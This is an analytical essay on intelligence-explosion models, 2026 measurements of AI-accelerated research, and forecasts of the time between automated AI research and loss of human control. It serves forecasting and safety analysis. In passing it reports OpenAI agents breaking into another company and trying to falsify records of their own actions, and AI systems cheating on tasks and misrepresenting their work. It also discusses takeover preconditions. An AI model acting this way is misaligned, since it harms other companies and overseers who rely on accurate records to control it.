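The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not justified the rate of growth they assume. Such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs strong evidence. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, some essential step to slow the rest, and physical resources to run short. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest, roughly steady gains in what computers can do.

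Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling computer chip density at the usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the same happens to AI software, a growing workforce of AI researchers might only just keep progress going.

The chip figures don't show that the loop would fizzle out, though. Density doubled about every two years for four decades, which is about twenty doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That gives an *r* of nearly 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but the results of research grew much faster than the effort. Chan and colleagues note one reason to discount this figure. Bloom and colleagues measured effort in dollars, so they counted equipment as well as people. A software explosion would have to happen without more equipment, so *r* would be lower.

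Thorstad's point about modest gains depends on how one measures ability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that chess programs have improved steadily in Elo points, but that Elo is logarithmic. A gain of 50 points a year raises a program's odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year, which is exponential growth. Nobody knows which scale best predicts how much a better AI would help with AI research, or how dangerous it would be.

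Thorstad's case for diminishing returns is most convincing for growth that continues for a long time. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. But reaching a tenfold pace takes only eight and a half doublings of software efficiency, to about 360 times its starting level. Diminishing returns would prevent this only if they set in soon after AI reaches the level of human experts, and Thorstad's general reasons don't establish when they will.

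### A curve that reaches infinity

Ord studies the most extreme version of the explosion, in which the growth curve becomes vertical. He starts with a simple equation for AI capability:

*dA/dt = k · A^p*

Ord calls the exponent *r*, but this section calls it *p* to distinguish it from the *r* of Chan and colleagues. For fully automated research, *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, while *r* = *λ*/*β*. Both exceed 1 exactly when *λ* exceeds *β*, but they are different quantities. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, for example, *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.5.

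If *p* is 1, capability grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. The curve then has a *vertical asymptote*, a date at which capability would become infinite.

With *p* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.69 a year, capability that starts at 1 would double in about a year if it kept growing at its initial percentage rate. The solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.345*t*)², which becomes infinite after 2.9 years.

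| Years since the start | Capability | Growth rate compared with the start | Time left before the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 years |
| 1.4 | 4 | 2 | 17 months |
| 2.3 | 25 | 5 | 7 months |
| 2.6 | 100 | 10 | 3.5 months |
| 2.87 | 10,000 | 100 | 11 days |
| 2.90 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 25 hours |

The equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. This assumption fails when predicted growth is fastest, because a large training run takes about three months. In the last 3.5 months, the equation predicts that capability will rise from 100 to infinity, including a more than hundredfold increase in under ten days, but the company would have time for only about one large training run.

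Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with steps. The *generation time* is how long an AI system takes to help build a better one. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many of these cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so an asymptote is impossible, however large that amount is. An asymptote is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the cycles took 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

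In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how computer speed could become infinite in a finite time. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years. Ord doubts this could happen, because a factory needs some minimum time to produce a new chip. He thinks it much more likely that growth would be very fast but remain finite.

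### How short can a generation become?

The explosion is still fast without the asymptote. Suppose that in the worked example, once capability has reached 100, the gains from research arrive only at the end of each three-month training run. Capability would be about 270 after the first run, 1,050 after the second and 6,900 after the third. The explosion would continue for several generations beyond the 3.5 months it takes on the smooth curve, each with a larger jump than the last.

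This gives people a little more time but fewer chances to learn. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would deprive society of experience it might have gained with systems of intermediate power. If a training run takes three months, there can be at most four new generations a year, but each could still be much more dangerous than the last. If one model shows the first warning signs and people lose control of its successor, the time between the two could be less than three months, because the successor may already be half trained when the signs appear.

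Chan and colleagues mention that companies could also shorten training runs by training more efficiently or by repeatedly upgrading a model that has already finished its main training. Once software is 360 times as efficient, a company could in principle repeat a 90-day run in six hours, but it would only get the same model. To get a more capable one, it would have to use some of the efficiency gain for more training, which would leave less for shortening the run.

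Upgrades that don't require retraining a model from scratch are the most likely route to changes within days or hours. They include further training on particular skills and better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. According to Forethought, one such innovation often improves performance on a particular kind of task as much as five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundred times would. Ord notes that an AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Such an upgrade could matter a great deal if a model were already close to being able to escape control, but it is much less likely to take a model from ordinary human ability to far beyond it within hours.

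Ord expects the generation time to fall as AI takes over the research from people, and then to reach a floor. Growth would accelerate while the generation time fell, then continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally slow down as AI approached some limit. He adds that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would still be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

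### Experiments need chips

If the number of chips is fixed, AI researchers have to share them both to run and to do experiments. A million new researchers with no way to test their ideas might add little to what the first thousand had found. Whether this shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research in 2024 and $700 million on salaries. After adjusting these figures, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up roughly two thirds of the research input. If labour contributes only the remaining third, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises total research effort by just 26%, and the effective *r* falls to a third of its previous value. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

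Their calculation assumes that computing can replace labour to a moderate degree. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily it can. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards computing would suggest that it can easily replace labour, while a small shift would suggest that it can't do so easily.

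The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily labour can replace chips in AI research. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and an intelligence explosion is possible if diminishing returns are mild enough. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research however much labour is added. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

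The two versions of the model produced opposite results. Counting the raw amount of computing gave an elasticity of 2.58, which favours an explosion. But researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, and those models keep growing. Counting experiments of that size instead gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

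The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. The number of full-size experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so it never changes in their data, and the data can hardly show what companies do when such experiments become scarce. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

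Researchers can also learn from small experiments. AI companies already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and millions of automated researchers might get better at it. But small tests could miss innovations that help mainly at large scale, and according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a few such innovations may account for much of the past gain in efficiency. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, which would be better evidence than any of these estimates.

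A shortage of chips could rule out endless acceleration and still leave people only months between the first warning signs and loss of control. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a formula in which labour and computing are poor replacements for each other. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would make software progress about 30 times as fast as now, so a year of progress would take about 12 days. If full-size experiments turn out to be essential, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, progress would depend on how fast companies can build data centres, and the interval would be more likely to last for years.

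### Data and the last human tasks

AI systems also need training data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will be too small to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Developers increasingly rely on problems whose answers a computer can check, as they did in mathematics, and AI research suits this approach fairly well. Data shortages are more likely in fields such as biology, where experiments take time. AI could therefore become far better at AI research and programming while its knowledge of other subjects grew more slowly. Whether this lengthened the warning interval would depend on which skills a takeover required.

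A few tasks that AI can't do could delay all the others. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, and the rest depended on it, research could never run more than ten times as fast. If they had to do a hundredth, the limit would be a hundred times. Forethought replies that people would concentrate on the remaining tasks, which would raise these limits. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks if the automation spreads fast enough, but they know of no data showing which tasks people would still have to do.

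People might deliberately keep the job of checking AI's work. A rule that a person must approve each new generation of AI would set a minimum time between generations, even after AI could do everything else. A five-week review would slow a company only a little at today's pace. At ten times that pace, it would set the company back about as much as a year's delay does now, and its competitors might not wait.

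### Seeing the loop take off

An accelerating loop of AI research might give its own warning, if people could recognise it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the loop to an epidemic and defines its reproduction number as the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research becomes harder. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next generation if this number is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1.

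When the number is just above 1, the acceleration is too slight to notice. A company could also progress very quickly with a number below 1 by spending more on people and chips. Burtsev therefore thinks that the loop could become self-sustaining before the usual measures of progress showed any change, and that fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. Ord similarly argues that even if growth rates rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, nobody could infer from this how growth would continue.

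The length of each cycle limits how fast the loop can amplify a gain. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the company adds. Only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can speed up that growth.

In Burtsev's model, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback. As he strengthens the feedback, this falls to 53 years, then 12, then 2.7, and finally less than six months. None of these figures is a forecast, because he chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour and set the basic pace from surveys that put human-level AI around 2050.

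In the fastest case, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than the half-year an improvement needs to feed back into research. All the feedback during that time therefore comes from gains that AI made before it reached human level. Someone who treated human-level AI as the first warning would be seeing the effects of research that was already complete.

Several companies can also form a loop together. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, no company has a reproduction number above 1, but improvements spread between them and the industry as a whole accelerates. Inspecting each company separately could miss this acceleration.

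The most useful measurements would track the feedback loop directly. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, and Burtsev would measure how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Companies could calculate both from their own records long before the effect became obvious in benchmark scores.

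## What measurements and forecasts say about the time left

The measurements published in 2026 cover the share of research work that AI does at Anthropic, how quickly Anthropic's models improve, and how well OpenAI's models predict text. These track the feedback loop less directly than Ord and Burtsev would like. All three have changed sharply since late 2025, but people disagree about why.

### How much of the research AI does

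At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only one part of research, so Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The change in speed could be much smaller than these figures suggest. If AI took over 26% of the work and nothing else changed, people would finish the rest in 74% of the time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup would be higher to the extent that AI also helps with work people still supervise closely, and lower if companies hand over the easiest tasks first, as they probably do. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic itself and depends on what the company counts as a task and as high-level supervision.

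According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Estimates like this are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. METR's past research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

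### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR also measured how much the models themselves had improved. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publicly relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the models' scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 have risen by about 29.

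That makes the recent pace 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

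A doubling could come from a steeper trend or from one large jump. If Anthropic simply built one unusually good model, the pace might soon return to normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone fit a jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the trend, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that a mixture also fits well, with a jump at Mythos and scores then climbing 1.63 times as fast as before it (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

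METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that evidence could help other developers go faster.

A similar acceleration has happened before with much less help from AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, progress on the ECI became two to three times as fast from September 2024. At the time, AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so a new training method can double the pace without any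 feedback loop. That earlier speed-up falls within METR's baseline period.

### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a multi-step calculation to argue that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold.

Capability depends on the amount of computing used in training and on how well the software uses it. If each used to contribute half of the yearly growth, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for total growth to double, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which allows for some of the speed-up having other causes.

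Researchers also need chips for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of them. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase in labour. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would be much more productive than giving each one a team of ten assistants.

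The result is very sensitive to the second step. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labour contributes only about a third of OpenAI's research effort, in which case the same acceleration would require between 8 and 27 times as much labour. Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but METR has criticised such surveys, so the match adds little support. A sceptic who finds a tenfold speed-up of researchers implausible could instead conclude that either AI causes less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or progress on benchmarks overstates progress in general.

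### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. *Log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

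*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki published the measure because he wants AI companies to base shared safety standards on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity, which falls as models improve, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

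In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an anonymous commenter argues that the curve bent because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. The bend comes at about the same time as a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then have used its accumulated chips for a few larger training runs. If this explanation is right, people were responsible for most of the acceleration, and the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. Crediting AI with the acceleration requires ruling this explanation out, and there are too few published data to do so.

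Loss also leaves out much of what makes models capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models took about a year and a half to gain 22 points on Anthropic's own index.

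OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone tests this explanation, the sevenfold figure is evidence of a big change in pretraining at one company, not of a sevenfold acceleration in AI.

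### Tests in which AI did poorly

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, it is surprising that it still fails at parts of their job. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days to complete. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or can't finish it, and then a person has to step in. In an early trial, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, but only for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

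Models also struggle with complex, messy work outside research. Wiblin describes experiments in which they run simulated vending machines, organise live events, or manage a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In July 2026 he considered the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI.

These findings are compatible with METR's partly because the two concern different kinds of work. AECI consists mostly of tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, unlike running a shop or choosing a research question. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a rough idea of how much this matters by comparing time horizons, where a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Compared with METR's standard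 tasks, the horizon is around 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies. A model that can manage a day's work on the standard tasks might therefore manage 20 days' work when checking is easy, but only a third or half of a day on ordinary company work.

AI can speed up a company's research a great deal without doing whole projects, while people still make most of the important choices. A human researcher can choose the question, have AI write the code and run the experiments, and then throw out a bad conclusion. If the speed-up depends on people making those choices, it will be limited until AI learns to make them well.

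AI may already be learning to judge which research ideas will work. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which models predicted this more accurately than experts in at least some situations. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they release, so the failures of public models may understate what AI can already do inside those companies. But these failures are still evidence against inferring from AI's coding skill that it can take over research next year. Wiblin warns that AI's performance on important messy tasks could lag behind its software engineering by many years, and that even among well-specified tasks where models average a 50% success rate, they fail about a third of the tasks every time.

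### When AI might take over AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Its main milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, reached roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Five days after METR's assessment came out, the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect this milestone to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

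They start from METR's estimates. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7. The group then used several methods to estimate when such a system would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
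| Extend the growing benefit from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Four of the methods depend on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so if those figures are misleading, most of the dates are wrong. The February date is also fragile, because the group's model gave a later date when the group added the assumption that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May.

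The group's past forecasts moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the date at which AI would replace human programmers, moving Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Three months later, the group calculated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It is reasonable to revise a forecast after surprising evidence, but this one could easily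 move back, given how far it moved in three months.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They expect much more automation in the next few years and think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. By some extrapolations they cite, AI will complete research projects by mid-2028 that take people months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people astonished by METR's findings should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about themselves.

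### From automated research to loss of control

The warning interval depends less on when AI takes over research than on what happens afterwards. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than earlier, people have more years to prepare. But if they still lose control three months later, they have no more time to respond to that sign. Forecasters often leave out the period after automation or give a single date that covers the periods before and after it.

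The AI Futures Project's next milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything and could automate all office work. The group gives a 35–65% chance of this before 2028. Nobody had a superhuman AI researcher when the group wrote in November 2026, so if the researcher comes first and both systems arrive before 2028, they must arrive within fourteen months of each other. The forecast therefore implies roughly even odds that AI will go from taking over AI research to outperforming experts at almost everything in about a year or less. *AI 2027* likewise allowed one year from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and lengthening that year to match the slower progress measured in February gave about 18 months.

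Subtracting one median forecast from another is a less reliable way to estimate the gap. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely: AI takes over research in 2028 and surpasses people at everything in 2034, it reaches those two points in 2030 and 2031, or it reaches them in 2035 and 2036. The median dates are 2030 and 2034, four years apart, but the gap is only one year in two of the three cases, so someone who planned for four years would probably have too little time.

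Christiano made his latest forecasts in November 2026, in a series of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, AI could take over within six to twelve months. The two forecasts are compatible, since a takeover can be possible within a year and much more likely within three. But both periods start in November 2026 and include the time needed to finish automating research. If automation took nine months and a takeover came after twelve, people would have three months between the two.

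This is a striking forecast from someone who has long argued that progress will be gradual, but it is compatible with that argument. He expected years of visible upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived, and AI companies' revenues, the results in mathematics and the break-in at Hugging Face could all be part of that upheaval.

Mowshowitz thinks it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control during 2027. Like the AI Futures Project, he expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that is better than people at everything, so he disagrees with the group more about when automation will come than about what follows it. Chan and colleagues consider a long gap more plausible, because AI could become superhuman at cybersecurity and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. That would give society more time to respond.

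The 2026 measurements can't settle this disagreement because they describe research in which people still take part, and the second period begins when people are no longer needed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. That makes a short gap more plausible, but it provides little evidence about returns to research effort or generation times once AI works alone. The best estimate is still the growth models' range of a few months to about three years, and the forecasters who have looked most closely at the new data favour the lower half.

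### Is a doubled pace a warning?

The doubled pace of AI progress is a warning sign because developers can't yet reliably make their systems do what they want. If they could, faster progress wouldn't by itself threaten human control, and it might be welcome. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company and tried to falsify records of their own actions. At twice the old pace, much more capable agents will replace them in half the time.

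In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven progress. Crossing that threshold could mean that people have less time than they thought, even if the current models are safe enough.

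If people treat the doubled pace as a first warning, they learned of it late. The acceleration began around October 2025. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about eleven months later, and METR published its assessment in November 2026. In Christiano's worst case, more than half of the time between the start of the acceleration and an AI takeover would have passed before METR published. Some delay was unavoidable because it takes several models to tell a trend from a single good result, but Anthropic could see those models before anyone else.

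### What an explosion would look like in the data

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, so the pace of progress keeps rising. A pace that doubled and then held steady would not qualify, though it would still be dangerous. Cotra argues that even holding that pace would require AI to contribute more and more labour as the easy ideas ran out. Chan and colleagues concluded that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they thought the newest systems were probably approaching it.

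The clearest evidence would be a second doubling that came sooner than the first, while the company's computing and staff grew no faster than before. On Anthropic's index, the pace would rise from 29 points a year to about 58, so the models would gain about 15 more points in half a year than they do now. That change would be large enough to see, since pairs of models that appeared to be earlier and later versions of the same model differed by less than two points in the data dprkay examined.

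METR's method would have trouble detecting anything but a large rise in the speed-up due to AI. The AI Futures Project puts that speed-up at 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If it rose by the same amount every six months, it would reach 2.2 in May 2027. If the part above 1 grew by the same factor every six months, it would reach about 3.5. METR's present estimate allows for anything between 1.3 and 3, so a result of 2.2 could mean steady acceleration or no change, while 3.5 would clearly stand out because it is above that range.

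The tests could also fail when they are most needed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are getting harder to measure. By July, the best models had reached the top of METR's range of tasks. Scores stop rising when models can do nearly everything on a test, so an intelligence explosion could look like a slowdown to anyone using last year's tests.

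Measures taken from the research itself don't have this ceiling. Chan and colleagues want companies to report what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how much less computing they need each year to reach the same capability. If the second figure improved faster with every new model while chips and staff grew as before, that would be strong evidence of an explosion, even if models had reached the top score on every benchmark. Companies could report these figures monthly, but for now outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of the public report.

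## What must happen between superhuman ability and loss of control

An AI system could surpass people at every kind of thinking while they still had the power to switch it off. To escape that power, it would need aims that conflict with human control, since otherwise it would have no reason to resist correction. It would also need access to computers, money, and people or machines that could carry out its plans, as well as an advantage over defenders who have AI of their own. Of these requirements, only the ones it still lacks at the first warning would lengthen the time between that warning and loss of control.

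The AI's aims are the hardest part to predict. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that taking over the world makes sense only for a system that cares about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. Short-term aims can still bring AI into conflict with its operators, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where most of the agents were only trying to pass a test. But passing a test doesn't require permanent control over anyone.

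Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, puts the conditions in the order in which they would have to come about. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes this chain:

1. Someone builds a superintelligent system.
2. The system either knows enough to cause a catastrophe or doesn't.
3. If it doesn't, it learns what is missing, quickly or slowly.
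4. It turns its knowledge into control over something decisive, quickly or slowly.
5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
6. It uses this ability at once, later or never.

"Quickly" means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means months to years, so a single slow step is enough to give people months. Luuk sets aside the question of the system's aims. He assumes that it would misuse its power as soon as it could, and asks how soon that would be.

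### Experiments take time

Luuk doubts that even a superintelligent system could quickly learn what it was missing if its plan required new physical technology. He compares it to Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity because nobody had yet made the measurements or developed the mathematics that Einstein built on. A superintelligent system would likewise start with the knowledge of its own time and would have to test new ideas in the world.

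In drug research, making a candidate molecule takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Running many experiments at once helps less when each one depends on the outcome of the last.

Luuk illustrates the argument with a simulation in which an agent searches through about 1,000 ideas, at least 900 of them useless. Some discoveries make others possible. The agent's intelligence is the probability that it tests the best available idea instead of a random one. This probability is 10% for an ordinary agent and 90% for a superintelligent one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenario and 100 in the physical scenario, however intelligent the agent is. The table shows the average time each agent took to make all the discoveries within its reach.

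| Scenario | Time per test | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Agent that always picks the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Physical | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |

Suppose a digital test takes an hour and a physical one therefore takes about four days. The superintelligent agent would finish in about ten hours in the digital scenario and 41 days in the physical one, where the ordinary agent would need a year. If each physical test took a month, the superintelligent agent would need about ten months.

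The advantage of intelligence also has a ceiling in this model. If *β* is the probability of picking the best idea and *r* is the share of available ideas that would work, then:

*chance that the next test succeeds = β + (1 − β) · r*

If one idea in a hundred would work, the superintelligent agent has a 90.1% chance of picking one that does and the ordinary agent has a 10.9% chance, so the superintelligent agent makes progress about eight times as fast. If half of the ideas would work, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing also does well. The ratio can never exceed nine (0.9 divided by 0.1).

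That ceiling depends entirely on the numbers Luuk chose. If human researchers picked the best idea one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, the ceiling would be 90, and nobody has measured which rate is closer to reality. The hundredfold difference between physical and digital tests is also an input to the simulation. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration of his framework, not a model of real AI systems.

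Luuk's key assumption is that greater intelligence doesn't shorten an individual experiment. But a superintelligent system might design one experiment that answers several questions, find a quick substitute for a slow test, or work out the answer from theory. Luuk replies that new methods need testing too, and that theoretical answers still have to be confirmed, which can take a long time. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and didn't detect it until 2012. He concedes that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out.

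The argument makes it hard to believe that an AI could invent and build decisive new technology within days, but it is much less useful for judging whether this would take two months or ten years. Clinical trials, for example, take years partly because they must show that a drug is safe, which an AI developing a weapon would not have to do. Still, ten one-month experiments run in sequence would add ten months to a warning interval that might otherwise last only a few.

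### Planning against people who have AI too

A takeover might also require the AI to outmanoeuvre people over months or years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that it would have a decisive advantage. They compare long-term planning to weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones over the next few days but their advantage shrinks further ahead. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another in ways that are hard to predict. A chess program can sacrifice its queen because it can work through the possible replies, but no one can work through all the ways a country might respond over ten years.

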